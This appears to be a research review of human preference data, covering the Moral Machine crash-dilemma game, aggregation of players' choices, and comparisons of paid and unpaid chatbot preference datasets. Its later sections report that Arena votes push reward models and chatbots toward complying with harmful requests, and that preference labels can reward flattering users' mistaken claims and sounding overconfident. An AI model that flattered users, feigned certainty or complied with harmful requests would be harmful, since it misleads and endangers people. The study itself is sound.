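Players chose to visit the site, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. About 586,000 gave details about themselves, and only 27% of those were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this by reweighting the American players who had taken the survey to match census data on gender, age, income and education. If women make up half of the population but a quarter of the players, for example, each woman's answers count for more. Reweighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, apart from the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. They also argued that the match between players' choices and known cultural differences was a sign of reliable data, but they warned policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

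Reweighting players by demographics can't correct for their reasons for playing. It can give more weight to a 60-year-old woman who enjoys moral puzzles, but it can't add the answers of one who finds the game distasteful and closes the page. If people who enjoy such dilemmas judge them differently from people who don't, the bias would remain within every age group and income bracket.

### The missing option

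In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game made it hard to express a preference for equality. Players had to choose which group the car would kill, and could not say that it should ignore gender.

To test this objection, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 2,352 people passed the attention checks. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a questionnaire about eight features. One version asked, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

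When participants had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% chose women. When they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for age. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

People might have picked equal treatment because it was the only option that didn't mention killing. So Bigman and Gray reworded that option for 843 Mechanical Turk workers to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Even then, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. But 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

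Bigman and Gray also proposed a thought experiment in which the game made players choose between black and white characters. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

In *Reply to*, published alongside the objection, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method of asking affects the answer, but argued that the two methods measure different things. The game shows how much weight people give to each consideration when it competes with others, while the questionnaire asks about general policies one at a time. Players who thought cars should ignore age could also have ignored it in the game and decided on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

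They also pointed out that the questionnaire was sensitive to wording. The reworded option reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support would presumably have fallen further if the option had read, in their example, "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data from the game. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each dimension, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The middle meant treating both equally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's own decisions, and 585,531 players moved at least one. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, species, the number of lives or obeying the law. Awad and colleagues found a clear conflict with the game's results only for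 social status, where players had tended to spare high-status characters but chose equal treatment on the slider.

Bigman and Gray are right that the game's results don't show that people want cars to discriminate. A person can want a car to ignore gender and, without contradiction, still save the woman if the only alternative is to save the man. But as the reply argues, the game measures trade-offs that separate policy questions can't, since a rule of treating everyone equally doesn't determine which way a car should turn when it has to hit somebody.

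But the argument that players could have ignored age is weaker than it looks, because many may have done so without the average showing it. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every player spared the young about three-quarters of the time. It could also mean that 49% of players always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, as someone who wanted equal treatment would.

The dispute also matters for chatbots, since a standard preference pair forces the same kind of choice. If developers trained a reward model on the forced answers about gender, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn the 87.7% into a lead of almost 2 points for saving women. Equal treatment would mean a lead of zero, and nothing in the training data would show that nearly everyone preferred it. Zhou left out a tie button in Armchair Commander, which is sensible when one image is clearly better, but on a moral question a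 tie may be the answer people care about most.

### Was it the format or the play?

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group is also the best available comparison between the players and a paid sample. Its members came from a paid panel, roughly resembled the general population and weren't playing a game, but their choices followed the same pattern as the players' choices. So the preference for saving women or high-status people probably didn't come from play or from an audience made up mostly of young men, since having to choose was enough to produce it without either.

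| | Players | Paid panel |
|---|---|---|
| Had to favour one group | Favoured the young, larger groups and, less strongly, women and high-status people | Favoured the same groups |
| Could choose equality | Usually chose it for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number or obeying the law | Usually chose it for everything except number |

The two sets of answers match in the direction of the preferences but not in their strength. A split of 87.7% to 12.3% in favor of saving women is a difference of 0.75. That is far above the 0.49 the game found for age, yet the game's preference for women was one of its weak ones. The question format probably explains the gap. Someone who cares only slightly about gender will still answer "save women" if the question mentions nothing else. In the game, the same person may save the men because they are crossing legally. A reward model learns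 the strength of a preference as well as its direction, so it would learn different values from the two sets of answers.

The bottom row of the table appears to show a real disagreement about age. Players using sliders still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of the paid panel wanted equal treatment. But the sliders had no label at the midpoint and started from the players' earlier choices, which may have influenced the final settings. The players also came from many more countries than the panel. Nobody gave the sliders to the panel or the panel's three-option question to the players, so it's impossible to tell whether play contributed to the disagreement.

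Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about more light-hearted games. The Moral Machine is grim and doesn't reward players for being amusing. In Cards Against Humanity, players are supposed to pick the funniest answer, so there is much more reason to expect the desire for a laugh to affect their choices.

### Turning players into voters

The first publication to use the game's data tried to automate the decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many doctors or dogs it involved and whether the people were crossing legally. They then estimated a separate set of weights, β, for every player, using the formula

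P(x chosen over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here x and z are the two outcomes. The dot means multiplying each difference between them by its weight and adding the results. Φ is a curve that turns the total into a probability, much like the sigmoid in a reward model.

The researchers averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights, counting each player equally. When the car faces a dilemma, the system scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under this averaged model, a wide range of common voting rules would accept the same winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later reached the same winner with a definition based on what the majority prefers.

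Averaging by player stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the result, because someone who played the Moral Machine for a week has one set of weights, just like someone who played once. But players with larger weights still have more influence. If two players give a weight of +0.4 to sparing people who cross legally and a third gives it −1.1, the average is −0.1, so the result favors the third player's preference over that of the other two. Large weights may reflect consistency as much as conviction, because the model assigns them to players whose answers closely follow a rule.

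Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse an alternative that avoids this by holding a separate vote on each decision the system will face and counting only which side each person's estimated preferences favour. The two players would then win by two votes to one. They prove that nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences under such a system, and illustrate their methods with people's real choices about trolley problems, kidney allocation, food donations and language models' responses.

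Noothigattu and colleagues tested their system on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing its choice with the result of a simulated vote among the players' individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when a dilemma had two possible outcomes and 95.1% when it had ten. This shows that averaging the models loses little information, but the researchers had no way to check whether the system chose what the players themselves would have voted for.

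Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that players might be poorly informed or answer hastily, but expected most of this noise to cancel out. Random mistakes do tend to cancel out, but the effect of a missing option doesn't, because every player faced the same two choices. They also questioned whether gender and profession should have any effect on who lives, but their system gives weight to these features because the game included them.

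Another problem was that each player had made only about 14 choices. In the researchers' simulations, even 30 choices per person led to the right winner just 84.3% of the time. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues eased this problem in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) by treating players as members of a group, such as a country. Their model assumes that each person's weights vary around the group's average. If a Danish player has answered only a few dilemmas, the model also uses other Danes' answers to estimate that player's weights. It also replaces the individual characters with 18 broader features, such as being old or being a doctor.

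Kim and colleagues trained the model on players' first eight decisions and had it predict the next five. Its predictions improved as they added players, and were better than those of versions that left out the groups or the differences between individuals. They also found that 1,727 American players took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predictions were uncertain. People clicking at random would have had no reason to slow down for hard cases, so this is good evidence that many players were thinking about their answers.

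### Language models and the players' answers

Researchers now commonly compare language models' choices with those of the players. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 crash dilemmas each. It calculated the nine effects that Awad and colleagues had measured in the players, then the distance between each model's results and the players'. A model ten times the size was about 21% closer to the players on average, and models that reason at length before answering were also closer. An earlier test of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), found that updating a model didn't consistently bring it closer to the players.

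Takemoto calls this distance a measure of alignment with human preferences, but it measures distance from forced choices. A model that matched the players perfectly on eight dimensions and ignored age would be 0.49 away from them. It would score worse than an otherwise identical model that favoured the young, even though about 80% of Bigman and Gray's paid panel wanted cars to treat young and old equally.

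In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used the game's results for individual countries to test a way of adjusting language models' answers without retraining them. They asked each model to answer as four different people from a country, three of different ages and one typical of the whole population, and moved its answer towards the average of the four. Across 20 countries, this reduced the distance from human preferences by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models and by 3% for the smallest. The researchers chose this test partly because its targets come from millions of human judgements instead of annotators, so they treated the volunteers' answers as a better standard than paid labels.

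*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country scores to judge robots run by language models, in dilemmas where nobody dies. The United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00 on the preference for saving more people over fewer. The scale sets the country with the weakest preference to zero, so Japan's score doesn't mean that Japanese players were indifferent to the number of deaths. It's also unclear whether choices about fatal crashes show how people want a robot to behave in less serious situations.

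All of this work tests or steers language models, and nobody appears to have published one trained directly on the players' choices. Such training would probably need little data to have an effect. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained language models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, and the models' choices became much more like people's. About 305 Moral Machine players make that many decisions in one session each.

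Models can also learn moral preferences without human labels. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on answers calculated from economic theory, one to act in its own interest and one to follow a rule that one could want everybody to follow. In crash dilemmas, both versions favoured saving more lives. But the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy a car that would save more lives when family members might be inside, while the other version's answers didn't change.

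Training on ordinary preference data may make models favor saving more lives, as the Moral Machine's players did. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared models before and after training on general preference pairs, and found that the training consistently made them more inclined to save the larger group. One small model's score for this tendency, that of Instella 3B, rose from 0.50 to 0.62. A model that agrees with the players on this point may therefore have learned the preference from labels about something else.

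## Do unpaid and paid preference datasets favour different things?

Unpaid and paid preference datasets favour different things, most clearly on refusals, offensive content and informal language. Visitors to Arena usually vote against a chatbot that refuses a request, whereas the paid workers who made HH-RLHF tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. But both groups like direct answers, and the paid datasets often disagree with one another. None of the datasets compared comes from a game. The unpaid labels are votes by Arena visitors and Reddit users, whose reasons for voting weren't recorded.

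### How to find out what a dataset favours

Researchers often choose a few features in advance, such as length or politeness, and test whether people like them. Movva and colleagues wanted to find features that nobody had thought to test, so they developed a three-step method.

The first step is to find how paired responses differ. A program converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. People can't interpret the resulting numbers, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the difference from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable contrast, such as lists versus paragraphs. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the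 second does.

The second step is to describe the features in words. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the responses differ. Another model then uses that description to judge 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements match its values better than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed.

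The third step tests whether each feature predicts people's choices:

P(first response chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here β measures the effect of the feature, γ accounts for people's preference for responses of a certain length, and α is a constant. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a win-rate change. For example, refusing has a win-rate change of −31 points on Arena. If two responses are equally long and only one refuses, people choose the refusal about 34.5% of the time and the other response 65.5%. A reward model that matched these rates would score the response that doesn't refuse about 0.64 points higher.

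Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the results mostly concern taste and values rather than whether people can spot a wrong answer.

### How far to trust the features

The features predict people's choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, so reducing each pair to about four features lost little.

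Some of Community Alignment's annotators had explained their choices in writing, so the features could be checked against their explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside machine learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer.

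However, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on HH-RLHF, compared with 93% on Arena. The list of features therefore leaves out most of what a reward model could learn from HH-RLHF, and the missing part may include values that nobody has described.

The descriptions are also approximate. In PRISM, a "neutral, formal tone" that avoids partisan language raised a response's win rate by 9 points, while a "neutral, informational tone" that avoids personal opinions lowered it by 8. These may be different kinds of neutrality, but the short descriptions don't make the difference clear.

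Movva and colleagues also caution that the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. People might choose responses with lists because lists are easier to read, or because the models that use lists also give better advice. A reward model can learn to score lists highly in either case.

### Where the datasets agree and disagree

Each dataset has its own set of features, so Movva and colleagues compared the datasets on 12 features general enough to appear in several of them. A language model judged which response showed each feature more in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. For each feature, they left out any dataset in which fewer than 5% of pairs differed.

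The table combines this comparison with the results for individual datasets. A dash means that Movva and colleagues do not single out any dataset.

| Feature of a response | Makes people more likely to choose it | Makes people less likely to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly and stays on topic | All five datasets | – |
| Uses structured formatting instead of plain paragraphs | Most datasets | – |
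| Is evasive or noncommittal | – | Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Refuses a harmful request | HH-RLHF | Arena |
| Has an informal or joking tone | Arena, Reddit | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Is critical and emphasises harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Movva and colleagues describe "a consistent trend" in which Reddit and Arena favour the opposite of what HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment favour. This is the best evidence that unpaid and paid datasets differ systematically. But the comparison includes only two unpaid datasets, and the disagreements they highlight don't all involve the same datasets. For example, they contrast Reddit with Community Alignment on critical responses, and Arena with PRISM on informal tone. Averaging across the paid datasets would hide these differences.

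### Refusals and harmful requests

Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on Arena and had a larger effect than any other feature. Cautious or noncommittal wording lowered the win rate by 21 points, and avoiding sexual content by 14. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one model had rightly refused a toxic request while the other had produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

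At least some Arena voters seem to prefer the more sexual of two responses even when neither model has refused. When Movva and colleagues removed the 8.8% of pairs in which a response explicitly refused, the effect of sexual content was unchanged, which suggests that it isn't only due to voters disliking refusals.

In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Avoiding harmful or unethical advice raised it by 14 points, as did a neutral tone without profanity. The instructions probably explain part of this, because workers on one part of the dataset had to pick the more harmful response, and the other counts as preferred.

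Paid annotators don't like refusals in general, though. In PRISM, giving an informative answer of several sentences, instead of refusing or replying with a brief acknowledgement, raised a response's win rate by 44 points. Declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14 points, and asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8. Participants wanted the chatbot to discuss topics such as abortion or religion, but in a balanced way.

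Whether people prefer a refusal depends on what the model refuses to do. A refusal may annoy both someone who wants to discuss abortion and someone who wants a pornographic story, but a developer might want to prohibit only the story. A reward model trained on either person's choices could learn to penalise refusals in general.

Early Arena voters showed similar preferences. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to rate the responses in an earlier set of Arena votes on 29 properties. When a prompt was unsafe, the three properties voters liked least were politeness, harmlessness and admitting limits.

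Li and colleagues also compared the voters with GPT-4-Turbo, which chose between the same responses. Their model predicted that, given two otherwise similar responses, people would choose the one without severe errors 63% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo would choose it 76% of the time. Minor errors had almost no effect on people's choices. Arena votes may therefore reflect how carefully people check responses as well as what they value. But overlooking errors can't easily explain why someone would vote for an openly offensive response.

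### Forty traits in three datasets

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a different method and reached similar conclusions about Arena. They used a fixed list of 40 traits, such as humour, politeness and offensiveness. For each trait, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two responses showed it more, or whether it didn't apply. The researchers then compared these judgements with people's choices.

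They used data from Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of responses. They summarise each trait with a number called its strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much more often than chance people choose the response with more of the trait. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they do half the time, and −1 if they never do.

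Strength shows how much a trait matters across a whole dataset, but people in two datasets can react very differently to a trait that has the same strength in both. Refusing has a strength of −0.05 in both Arena and PRISM, so the two groups look equally opposed to refusals. But κ is −0.75 for Arena, where the trait applies to 7% of pairs, and −0.33 for PRISM, where it applies to 16%.

The share of people who chose the response with more of a trait is (1 + κ) / 2. On Arena, people chose the more refusing response about 13% of the time, compared with about 34% in PRISM. The table gives this share for other traits. A figure above 50% means that people favoured the trait, and the last column gives the range of relevance across the three datasets.

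| Response that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM | Pairs to which the trait applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more offensive | 87% | 15% | 29% | 1–2% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% | 5–16% |
| contains less harmful information | 34% | 67% | 69% | 6–12% |
| includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 66% | 64% | 19–48% |
| is more polite | 51% | 71% | 63% | 34–58% |
| uses more humour | 69% | 73% | 42% | 1–5% |
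| uses more casual language | 60% | 60% | 35% | 7–17% |
| has more structured formatting | 62% | 75% | 73% | 20–71% |
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 65% | 61% | 22–44% |

Arena voters usually chose the more offensive and more harmful response, and were indifferent to politeness and ethical considerations. Annotators for the other two datasets tended to favour both, and to choose the less offensive and less harmful response. Offensiveness applied to only about a hundred of the 10,000 Arena pairs, but the gap in how often the more offensive response was chosen, 87% versus 15%, is much too large to be due to chance.

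Humour and casual language don't divide the datasets in the same way. MultiPref's annotators favoured both about as much as Arena's voters did, while PRISM's participants clearly preferred less casual language. PRISM's 42% for humour comes from fewer than a hundred pairs, so it could be due to chance. PRISM also encouraged its participants to discuss controversial subjects, where a joke is more likely to seem out of place. The results count against the idea that paid annotators always want a serious chatbot.

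Movva and colleagues found a smaller effect of refusals on Arena than Findeis and colleagues did, with people choosing them about 34.5% of the time rather than 13%. Movva and colleagues' refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, while Findeis and colleagues' trait applied to 7%. The feature probably included milder cases, such as partial refusals. The two analyses also handled length and prompt selection differently.

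Both methods indicate that Arena's voters dislike refusals and tolerate harmful content, and that PRISM's participants prefer a more formal tone. Both teams used PRISM and the same release of Arena votes, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the findings don't depend on the sparse autoencoder.

Both teams also relied on language models to interpret responses. For *Feedback Forensics*, one researcher checked Gemini's judgements by labelling 100 pairs for ten traits. When the researcher and Gemini both marked a trait as applicable, they picked the same response 86% of the time on average. They always agreed about which response refused, but only 61% of the time about which was more factually correct. The finding that people in all three datasets favour more accurate responses is therefore much less secure than the finding about refusals.

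### What both groups want

Many of the strongest preferences are about practical advice and formatting rather than fun. In Community Alignment, giving direct, practical suggestions raised a response's win rate by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered it by 48. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points.

Individual annotators differ even on these shared preferences. Community Alignment as a whole strongly favours lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs.

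Many people read Reddit in their spare time, so its votes are a good test of what people want when they vote for pleasure. Concise, direct advice raised a comment's win rate by 31 points, and a long explanation or personal anecdote raised it by 29. Slang raised it by only 7 points, and a joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance by 3. A brief reply without much substance lowered it by 12. A reward model trained on these votes should therefore score substance much higher than jokes.

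The 3-point effect for jokes may not be real, since only 12 of the 25 Reddit features had a statistically significant effect on people's choices, and 15 had larger effects than jokes. The direct comparison across datasets is better evidence. In that comparison, flippant jokes raised the win rate on both Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

Paid and unpaid labels could also teach a reward model some of the same bad habits. Expressing uncertainty instead of giving an answer lowered the win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM, and Arena's voters disliked cautious wording. People may simply want a useful answer, but a reward model could learn that admitting uncertainty is always bad, and train a chatbot to sound confident when it should say that it doesn't know. Movva and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found overconfidence in models trained on HH-RLHF, a paid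 dataset.

### Do unpaid voters prefer flattery?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use chatbots for enjoyment reward flattery more than paid annotators do. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, the unpaid group was less easily flattered on one measure. Reddit's users favoured comments that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment's paid annotators disliked such responses and preferred optimistic ones.

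Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the question in Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. A language model scored each response from 0, for strongly challenging what the user had said, to 6, for explicitly endorsing it. The researchers then calculated

agreement gap = P(chosen response agrees more) − P(chosen response agrees less)

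In HH-RLHF, for example, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two responses scored the same in the remaining 39.6%. The table shows this gap in percentage points, first for all claims as scored by three language models, then for particular kinds of claim as scored by the main one, Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
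|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, scored by Gemini 3 Flash | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| All claims, scored by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +10.2 | +7.1 | +1.5 |
| All claims, scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro | +9.2 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, Arena's unpaid voters and HH-RLHF's paid workers favoured agreement to a similar extent, and which group favoured it more depends on the model used for scoring. The two paid datasets differ more from each other than HH-RLHF does from Arena.

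Community Alignment's gap is small partly because the two responses in 70% of its pairs were equally agreeable. These ties don't explain all of the difference, though, because when the responses did differ, people chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in both Arena and HH-RLHF.

Favouring agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because sometimes the user is right. When a factual claim was valid, the gap was about 14 points in both Arena and HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the overall figures are therefore only weak evidence that preference data teaches chatbots to flatter people.

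Arena looks worse on invalid claims, which are the better test. When users made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, such as a poor excuse for treating a friend badly, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. The paid groups showed little preference either way. Arena's voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high, while HH-RLHF's workers favoured it less.

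Findeis and colleagues found a similar pattern for responses that agree with the user even when the user is factually wrong. People chose the response that did more of this about 65% of the time on Arena, 46% in PRISM and 32% in MultiPref. The trait applied to at most 5% of pairs, and the figure for invalid moral claims may also come from a small sample, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 cases. Still, both analyses suggest that Arena's voters are more willing than paid annotators to favour responses that endorse their mistakes.

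One possible reason is that Arena's visitors judge responses to claims they made themselves. If so, personal involvement might be the cause, rather than fun or the lack of pay.

### Differences within a single source

People who use the same website for the same reward can favour opposite traits, depending on what they have asked for. Findeis and colleagues compared three kinds of writing task on Arena. For professional emails, voters favoured more concise responses, with a strength of 0.10. For song lyrics they disfavoured them, with a strength of −0.12. The tasks differed more than the three datasets did on several traits:

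| Trait | Largest difference in strength between Arena's writing tasks | Largest difference in strength between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| More concise | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| More formal language | 0.22 | 0.14 |

If Arena's visitors asked for more emails and fewer songs, its data would appear to show a growing taste for brevity even if nobody had changed their mind. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, warns that the same annotators may favour different traits in different contexts. The three tasks don't include harmful requests, so they can't show whether the gap on refusals would disappear if everyone had typed the same prompts.

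Annotators' expertise has a smaller effect. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, so differences in prompts and responses can't explain any gap between them. Both groups favoured longer responses, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. Separate sets of labels from the same type of annotator differed by no more than 0.02, so the gap between the types is probably real. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs and favoured length slightly more than either group, at 0.38. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely more on simple rules of thumb. A developer who replaces non-experts with experts could therefore change how strongly a reward model favours long responses, without changing the prompts or responses.

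## Do reward models learn these differences, and can they be corrected?

Reward models learn the clearest of these differences, the one over refusals. A reward model trained on Arena votes strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals, and a chatbot tuned on Arena votes became much less safe. Changing a thousand labels partly reversed this, but someone first had to decide that the voters were wrong. Some other values depend heavily on the language model that a reward model starts from, so the labels can influence them less.

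### A thousand flipped labels

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, starting from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They tested it on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The safety section has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply. A reward model gets a prompt right only if it scores the refusal highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

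The Arena-trained model scored 8.9%, while a model whose rankings were unrelated to refusal would have scored near 25%. The Arena-trained model ranked a compliant response first for 91% of the prompts, so it clearly favored compliance.

Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal usually won, and trained the reward model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%. Its scores on the rest of the benchmark, which includes maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

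Both reward models started from the same language model and saw the same prompts and responses. Only the labels on those 1,000 pairs differed, so the labels must have caused the change. If Llama's own leanings had produced the low score, swapping labels would have made little difference. The swaps also did more than add noise. Noise would have weakened the preference for compliance and moved the score towards 25%, but the score went well past that.

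A thousand labels was also a small share of the data, which came from two Arena releases with roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

A reward model from Skywork, an AI developer, provides a rougher check. Skywork built it on a language model of the same name and size, and it scored 93.1% on safety in Malik and colleagues' tests. Skywork used different data and training settings, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B can clearly favour refusals.

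The corrected model still got more than half of the safety prompts wrong. Refusing is always the right answer in this part of the benchmark, so a model that scored every refusal highly would get 100%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model learned to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

A reward model with a bad safety score won't necessarily produce an unsafe chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and found that a model's overall benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks. But they measured quality on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions, not safety.

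Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already tested chatbots directly. They tuned a separate copy of one chatbot, Tülu 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preference pairs. Their safety score combined ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. The table shows the results for the datasets most relevant to comparing paid and unpaid labels.

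| Tuned on | Who chose | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting chatbot) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | Unpaid visitors | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Arena votes, 2024 | Unpaid visitors | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| Reddit votes (SHP-2) | Unpaid users | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| StackExchange votes | Unpaid users | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |

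These chatbots are old, but the comparison is still useful because every copy started from the same model. Training with Arena votes lowered the chatbot's safety score by 24 to 34 points, and no other dataset among the 14 lowered it by more than about two.

Lack of pay can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit and StackExchange users are also unpaid and their votes barely changed the safety score. People asking strangers for cooking tips or help with code probably make few requests that ought to be refused, so the votes contain little evidence about refusing. Arena's visitors do make such requests, and then vote for the model that complies.

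The same votes improved the chatbot's ability to follow instructions more than any other human-labelled or web-scraped dataset in the comparison did. A developer who discarded Arena's data to protect safety would lose that benefit.

The training method also matters. Ivison and colleagues' chatbot scored 79.4 on safety when they trained a reward model on the 2023 Arena votes and then used reinforcement learning, compared with 67.3 when they used DPO. On the other four datasets where they compared the two methods, safety differed by less than a point. One possible reason for the gap on the Arena data is that DPO directly raises the probability of the unsafe answer a voter picked. Reinforcement learning rewards only responses the chatbot produces itself, and a chatbot that starts out refusing seldom produces unsafe ones.

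Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune one chatbot with 17 different reward models. The results were much worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the chatbot's or came from a different line of language models. A reward model trained on prompts that suit a game might therefore steer a general chatbot badly, regardless of what the players valued.

### What the base model keeps

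The flipped labels show that a reward model can learn a value from its voters. Christian and colleagues found a value that is much harder to change with labels.

They borrowed two categories from psychology. Agency covers words about individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers words about relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They had ten leading reward models score such words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

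Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before anyone trained them as reward models. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities the original models gave to the words.

To test whether preference data could remove the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained pairs of them with identical data and settings. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from a Skywork dataset and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The choice of dataset had little effect on the final gap, but the number of comparisons mattered. It took roughly 100,000 to close the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, and even then, a model built on Qwen still differed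 from the Llama one.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the source of labels shapes a reward model's values. Neither dataset represents paid or unpaid labels, so the experiment didn't test that contrast. It also measured the distance between two reward models, which could stay the same even if a change of source moved both in the same direction.

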